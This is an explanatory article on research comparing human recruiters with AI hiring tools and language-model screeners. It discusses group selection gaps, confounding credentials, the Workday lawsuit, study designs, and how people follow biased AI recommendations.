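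The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied only to positions related to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

### A vendor tests its own model

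*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* compares Eightfold's trained screening model, Match Score, with nine language models, and also covers gaps between demographic groups. All four authors work for Eightfold, which has an obvious interest in showing that employers need a specialist product. The paper uses data from the company's own bias audit, with names and other personal details removed from the résumés. It counts a candidate as selected if their score was at or above the model's median.

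| | Match Score | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Lowest ratio by gender | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Lowest ratio by race | 0.96 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Lowest ratio by race and gender combined | 0.91 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

By race, eight of the nine language models fell below 0.8. The paper's detailed figures for GPT-4o show a different pattern from the familiar one between Black and white applicants.

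| Group | Selected by Match Score | Selected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% |

GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants. Its margin of error is about 0.07, so the true ratio could also be above the threshold. Black applicants' selection rate was 96% of white applicants'.

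The data can't establish that the language models' gaps come from "inherent bias", as Eightfold says. The models never saw names, and the groups may have had different qualifications or applied for different jobs. Eightfold also pooled all the jobs, which can create or hide gaps, so Match Score's near-equal figures might not hold for each job.

Match Score's lead in accuracy also depends on the measure. AUC covers the whole ranking, but employers select candidates above a cut-off. The F1 score is high when a model selects most of the successful candidates and few unsuccessful ones. At the median cut-off that Eightfold used for the ratios, it was 0.753 for Match Score and 0.749 for GPT-4.1. The paper also doesn't say whether recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before making their choices. If they did, that would inflate its apparent accuracy.

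### The missing recruiters

A tool's adverse-impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool widened or narrowed the gap between groups' selection rates. Suppose a tool passes 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If recruiters screening the same people for the same job would have passed 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the tool has helped Black applicants, but if recruiters would have passed 40% and 36%, it has hurt them.

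Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the pymetrics researchers' summary of their study, says that the tools "increase racial bias". Their paper doesn't show an increase, because it has no selection rates for recruiters in those positions. A tool could increase or reduce bias relative to recruiters. Li and colleagues could compare the two at one firm, where one algorithm picked a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did and another picked a much larger share.

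Bommasani and colleagues mention one possible benchmark, an estimate by Kline and colleagues that 7% of positions in their experiment discriminated against Black names. Comparing this with the 10.6% for pymetrics doesn't show that the software is worse, because the 7% measures the effect of names and the 10.6% measures gaps between groups.

Eightfold had better data for a comparison. The data show which candidates got an on-site interview, an offer or a job, so Eightfold could have calculated the employers' own success rates for each group, but the paper doesn't report them. Even those rates wouldn't reflect human judgment alone if Match Score had influenced the decisions. An employer could get a clean comparison by running a tool for a few months while recruiters decide as usual without seeing its scores, then comparing the candidates they passed with those the tool would have passed.

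A lawsuit against the software company Workday might produce some of the missing data. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's AI tools disadvantage Black, female, older and disabled people, which the company denies. No court has yet decided whether they do. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must also face claims under California law. On 10 November Workday opposed the applicants' request to sue as a class and asked the judge to break up a group of over 15,000 people with age claims. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

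The applicants have so far been unable to get the most useful records through the court. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, which are legally privileged, or its customers' applicant data, which it doesn't control. The applicants have subpoenaed other companies, some of which replied that Workday should supply the data. Workday says the applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. Comparing selection rates between these two groups would be a start, although the groups probably differ in more than their software.

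## Why do most comparisons fail to show what causes the difference?

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that comparisons of recruiters and language models often use data from different settings or observational data, where researchers collect ratings without changing anything about the applicants. Both make it hard to tell what caused a difference. When recruiters and an AI tool treat applicants differently, there are also three separate causal questions: how a name affects each screener's decision, how a credential affects it, and how the people hired would change if the employer replaced the recruiters with the tool. Evidence on one may not help answer the others.

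### One certificate, two group gaps

Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B hold a certificate. The groups are otherwise alike, and group membership is hidden from both the human raters and the model. The raters add 1 point to an applicant's score for the certificate, and the model adds 0.5.

Group A's average score is then 0.4 points higher than group B's when people do the rating, and 0.2 points higher when the model does. Neither the people nor the model has a name effect, since changing an applicant's group would leave the score unchanged, but the people look twice as biased. The certificate is a confounder, because it is associated with both group membership and a higher score.

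In general, for one credential:

gap = direct effect of group + weight × difference in credentials

The direct effect is the gap that would remain if both groups had the same credentials. For the people, the formula gives 0 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4, and for the model it gives 0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. If there is more than one credential, each adds its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups on that credential.

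A researcher can't identify the cause of a gap from the gap alone. These three screeners all produce the same gap with the same applicants.

| Screener | Direct effect of being in group A | Weight of certificate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores group, gives the certificate some weight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Favours group A, ignores the certificate | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Favours group B, gives the certificate a lot of weight | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

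Having people and a model rate the same résumés doesn't solve this. It guarantees that the difference in credentials is the same for both, but that difference cancels out only if both also give the credentials the same weight. Subtracting one gap from the other gives:

difference in gaps = difference in direct effects + difference in weights × difference in credentials

In the example, this is 0 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2, so all of the people's apparent extra bias comes from the certificate.

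Researchers can account for a credential they have recorded by comparing only people who match on it. Each screener gives both groups the same average score among people who hold the certificate, and also among people who don't. But researchers can't do this for anything missing from their data. If they know only whether someone has a certificate, and group A's certificates tend to come from a provider the raters prefer, a gap will remain among certificate holders and look like a direct effect of group. When Avery and colleagues controlled for applicants' characteristics, the interview tool's gap in favour of women fell by about half. Better data might have explained all, some or none of the remaining gap.

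In their study of 736 real résumés, Vaishampayan and colleagues write that they manipulated no variables, which limits any causal conclusion, and that they don't directly analyze bias. Yet in their abstract they refer to "group differences (i.e., bias)", as if the two were the same.

### Who would gain if the tool took over?

The size of a gap also doesn't show what would happen if a model replaced recruiters. For example, 100 applicants from each group might compete for 80 places at the next stage, with only the certificate distinguishing them. Recruiters and the model would then choose the same 80 certificate holders, 60 from group A and 20 from group B. The model's gap in scores is half the recruiters' gap, but switching to the model wouldn't change who advances.

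Suppose that half of the applicants in each group have relevant experience, whether or not they hold the certificate, and that the people and the model both add 0.7 points for experience. The gaps in average scores are still 0.4 and 0.2, because experience is equally common in both groups. But the people rank someone with only the certificate (1.0) above someone with only experience (0.7), while the model ranks the certificate holder lower (0.5 against 0.7). The table shows who goes forward, with ties broken at random.

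| | Sent forward by people | Sent forward by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate is the only difference | 60 from A, 20 from B | 60 from A, 20 from B |
| Experience also counts | 60 from A, 20 from B | about 43 from A, 37 from B |

The same two gaps could therefore occur whether nothing changes or group B gets almost twice as many places. An employer also needs to know whether the new picks would do well in the job, but can't learn this from past records if recruiters rejected similar people (the selective labels problem).

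### Other things that differ between studies

The two sides of a comparison often differ in more than who or what does the screening. For example, people and models may screen for different things. In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) paid 54 professional recruiters in the United States to assess 16 fictitious applications each for a software engineering job. The recruiters decided whether to offer each applicant an interview and estimated how likely the applicant was to accept the interview, pass it, and accept a job offer.

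Cowgill and Perkowski conclude that recruiters put about two-thirds of the weight on what the employer would do and one-third on what the applicant would do. Their main regression suggests a split closer to three-quarters and one-quarter, with a coefficient of 1.64 for passing the interview and a total of 0.62 for the two estimates of acceptance. A recruiter may therefore pass over a strong applicant who seems likely to say no. When a language model is asked to rate how well a résumé fits a job, the applicant's likely answer is not part of the task. The recruiter may thus give a credential less weight than the model does without judging it to be worth less.

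This also complicates correspondence studies, which researchers usually interpret as tests of what employers want. The recruiters in this experiment thought women were about four percentage points more likely than men to accept a job offer. A name can therefore affect a decision because the recruiter uses it to guess how the applicant will behave. Such guesses matter less at some employers. Cowgill reports that the company in his field experiment didn't drop good candidates on the assumption that they would never join.

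Results also depend on which people provide the human judgments. In Cowgill and Perkowski's experiment, a degree from an elite university raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 14 percentage points and experience at a large company raised it by 9, although the recruiters didn't expect either kind of applicant to be more likely to be hired. When Cowgill and Perkowski also surveyed about 250 software engineering managers about similar candidates, they found that an elite degree helped candidates by 21 points with the recruiters but only 5 with the managers. Cowgill and Perkowski suggest that recruiters may be trying to impress the employer with candidates it will like, but they treat the survey evidence as tentative because the managers were answering hypothetical questions.

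A model that added 10 points for an elite degree would undervalue the degree by the recruiters' standard and overvalue it by the managers'. If recruiters and managers can differ this much, students may differ from both. This is a reason for caution about the 736-résumé study, in which students did the human ratings, although their scores closely matched those of three practitioners on a sample.

The same study compared the average of four people's ratings with a single run of GPT-4. Averaging cancels out some of each person's random error, so the scores are less spread out. This increases Cohen's d for any group gap, because Cohen's d is the gap divided by the spread. Suppose the gap is 0.4 points, the applicants' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group, and each rater adds independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. Cohen's d would then be about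 0.35 for a single rater and 0.45 for the average of four.

One rater: d = 0.4 / √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.35

Average of four raters: d = 0.4 / √(0.8² + 0.8²/4) ≈ 0.45

Neither the gap in points nor anyone's bias has changed. Averaging several runs of the model wouldn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because a model tends to repeat its own quirks. Hoffmann and colleagues ran Gemini three times on each pair of profile and project, and the score varied in only about 2.5% of pairs. Four people have different quirks, so averaging their ratings partly cancels them out. Employers usually have one recruiter read each résumé, so individual ratings might be the more realistic comparison.

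Recruiters and screening tools may have different information, which can give either one an advantage. The recruiters at Cowgill's company could look up past candidates in its personnel database, search the internet for an unfamiliar college or ask a friend about it. The screening model could do none of this, which makes its better results more impressive. But Cowgill also notes that such models generally don't receive names or demographic data. If the recruiters could see names, the model may have selected more women and minority candidates because it didn't see names, because it weighted credentials differently, or both.

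When an employer introduces a test, the tool gets information that the recruiter never had. Cowgill points out that part of the benefit may then come from the new questions rather than from better judgment of the answers. He avoided this problem by having the model and the recruiters work from the same résumés.

The same screener will produce different gaps with different applicants. If 50% of group B held the certificate instead of 20%, the people's gap would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 and the model's from 0.2 to 0.05. A researcher who tested people on the original applicants and the model on the new ones would find gaps of 0.4 and 0.05, and might conclude that people were eight times as biased as the model. In real studies, the applicant pools can differ far more than this. Cowgill's random override covered only the 2% of applicants the model ranked highest, so its results may not hold for lower-ranked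 applicants.

Differences between model versions cause similar confusion. Vaishampayan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's gaps between groups were no larger overall than people's, while earlier studies found that GPT-3.5 was biased against some groups. But the earlier studies also changed the names on résumés and set different tasks, such as judging willingness to hire or writing cover letters. Vaishampayan and colleagues instead asked for separate ratings of each credential, which they think should reduce the influence of names. Because the model, method and task all differed, nobody can tell which one explains the results. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 14 models on the same applications.

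### When people see the tool's advice

Many employers have a person review what the tool recommends. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which four in five organizations with such tools said they never reject an application before a person has looked at it. Studies that test people and tools separately may therefore not describe how employers use the tools.

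Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested what happens when people see biased advice in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their 528 participants were US adults found through Prolific, an online survey platform. They weren't recruiters, although when asked about their experience of hiring and managing staff, they most often said they had a small amount. Norton (2026) wrongly calls them recruiters in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

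In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In each remaining trial, the participant had chosen either both white men and one of the other qualified men, or one white man and both of the other qualified men.

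ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers made up the AI's recommendations. In some trials, the AI recommended white men more often than others, at rates the researchers had measured in real models. In others, it did the reverse or recommended only one group. The table shows the estimated share of trials in which participants chose both white men.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
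|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured white men | 75% | 70% |
| Usually favoured the other men | 25% | 23% |
| Only white men | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other men | 9% | 14% |

The differences between participants' choices with no advice and with neutral advice could be due to chance. When the AI recommended only one group, participants chose both of that group's candidates about 90% of the time for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and 85% to 86% of the time for low-status ones, such as housekeeper. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white men 74% of the time and participants did so 75%.

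The participants passed on most of the AI tool's bias, although they would have shown no clear racial preference if tested without AI. Even those who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions. Someone who had tested them only without AI might have wrongly concluded that human review would correct a biased tool.

But the four main candidates were equally qualified, so the AI's advice was often the only obvious reason to prefer one, and following it didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow advice to interview someone clearly worse. Experienced recruiters with more time might rely on the AI's advice less, though participants' own hiring experience made no detectable difference here.

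The university says that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. That result is much less certain than the main one. Wilson and colleagues found that the effect of taking the test first depended on the job's status, but none of their follow-up comparisons were statistically significant.

Cowgill found some evidence that professional screeners deferred to the model. When they assessed applicants without knowing the model's choice, they agreed with it on about 60% of those who hadn't withdrawn. They agreed on 85% when they knew the model had recommended the applicant. However, those applicants were already guaranteed an interview, so agreeing had no effect on who got one. Cowgill also states that the company hid the model's role from ordinary recruiting staff, so it is unclear who these screeners were.

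Managers sometimes overrule a screening tool's recommendations. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. This suggests that they often overruled the test because of bias or error, not because they had information that the test didn't capture. But the managers chose when to overrule it, and those who did so may have worked in places where it was harder to recruit.

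When a recruiter and a tool make decisions together, the quality of those decisions depends on which recommendations the recruiter overrules. Suppose the tool is right about 70 of 100 applicants, and the recruiter overrules it in 10 cases. If the tool was wrong in all 10, the pair gets 80 right, but if it was right in all 10, they get only 60. Measuring the tool's and the recruiter's accuracy separately doesn't show which will happen. Vaishampayan and colleagues suggest that people could rate résumés independently first, then review those where they and the model strongly disagree. This would at least keep the tool from influencing the first human rating.

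### What each design can show

Researchers have four main ways to compare recruiters with a tool. The last column of the table shows the result each would give in the certificate example.

| Design | What it identifies | What it misses | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational: both rate the same real résumés | Agreement, and each one's group gap among those applicants | Whether a gap comes from names, credentials or both | Gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 |
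| Name swap: both rate résumés that differ only in the name | Each one's name effect | The weight of credentials, and the gaps between real groups | No name effect for either |
| Factorial experiment on both: attributes vary independently | Each one's weight for every attribute tested, including the name | What happens with a realistic mix of applicants | Weights of 1 and 0.5, and no name effect |
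| Random assignment of applicants to a recruiter or the tool | How replacing the recruiter changes who goes forward at that employer | Which names or credentials explain the change | No change, or about 17 more places for group B |

Random assignment is the only one of these designs that directly measures the effect of replacing the recruiter, but it is the hardest to carry out. Recruiters who can see the personnel database may notice that someone they rejected got an interview anyway, look into why, and judge later applicants differently. To prevent this, the company Cowgill studied recorded the model's picks as if a person had made them. If the number of jobs is fixed, a candidate from one branch of the trial can also take a place from someone in the other.

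Even a well-run trial may not explain its result. Jabarian and Henkel showed that AI-led interviews led to more offers, but not why. An employer could learn more by randomly assigning applicants to recruiters alone, the tool alone, or recruiters who see the tool's advice. It could also have the recruiters and the tool rate the same set of profiles whose traits vary independently, which would help explain any difference in whom they chose.

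### Why observational studies are still useful

Experiments are more controlled but somewhat less realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their factorial profiles don't represent the people on the platform. In real applications, experienced freelancers tend to charge higher rates and have longer records of past projects. In a factorial experiment, a veteran with no record and a low rate influences the results as much as a far more typical freelancer. The invented profiles were also tidier than most résumés and described some attributes in more detail than others, which may have affected the weights.

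Vaishampayan and colleagues defend their use of real résumés on similar grounds, arguing that anonymized résumés can lose information and that made-up ones may be rated differently from real ones. They also used descriptions of the jobs the applicants had applied for. An employer choosing a tool for its own vacancies needs to know how the tool treats real applicants, whose traits are correlated.

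A gap between groups can also matter even if no one reacts to a name. If the certificate in the example has little to do with the job, members of group B lose places for no good reason, and only data on real applicants would show how many.

Observational work can also suggest what to test next. Vaishampayan and colleagues read through disagreements and found that the prompt lacked a scoring rule for certificates. They then ran a second round of ratings with the rule added, which was a small experiment on its effect.
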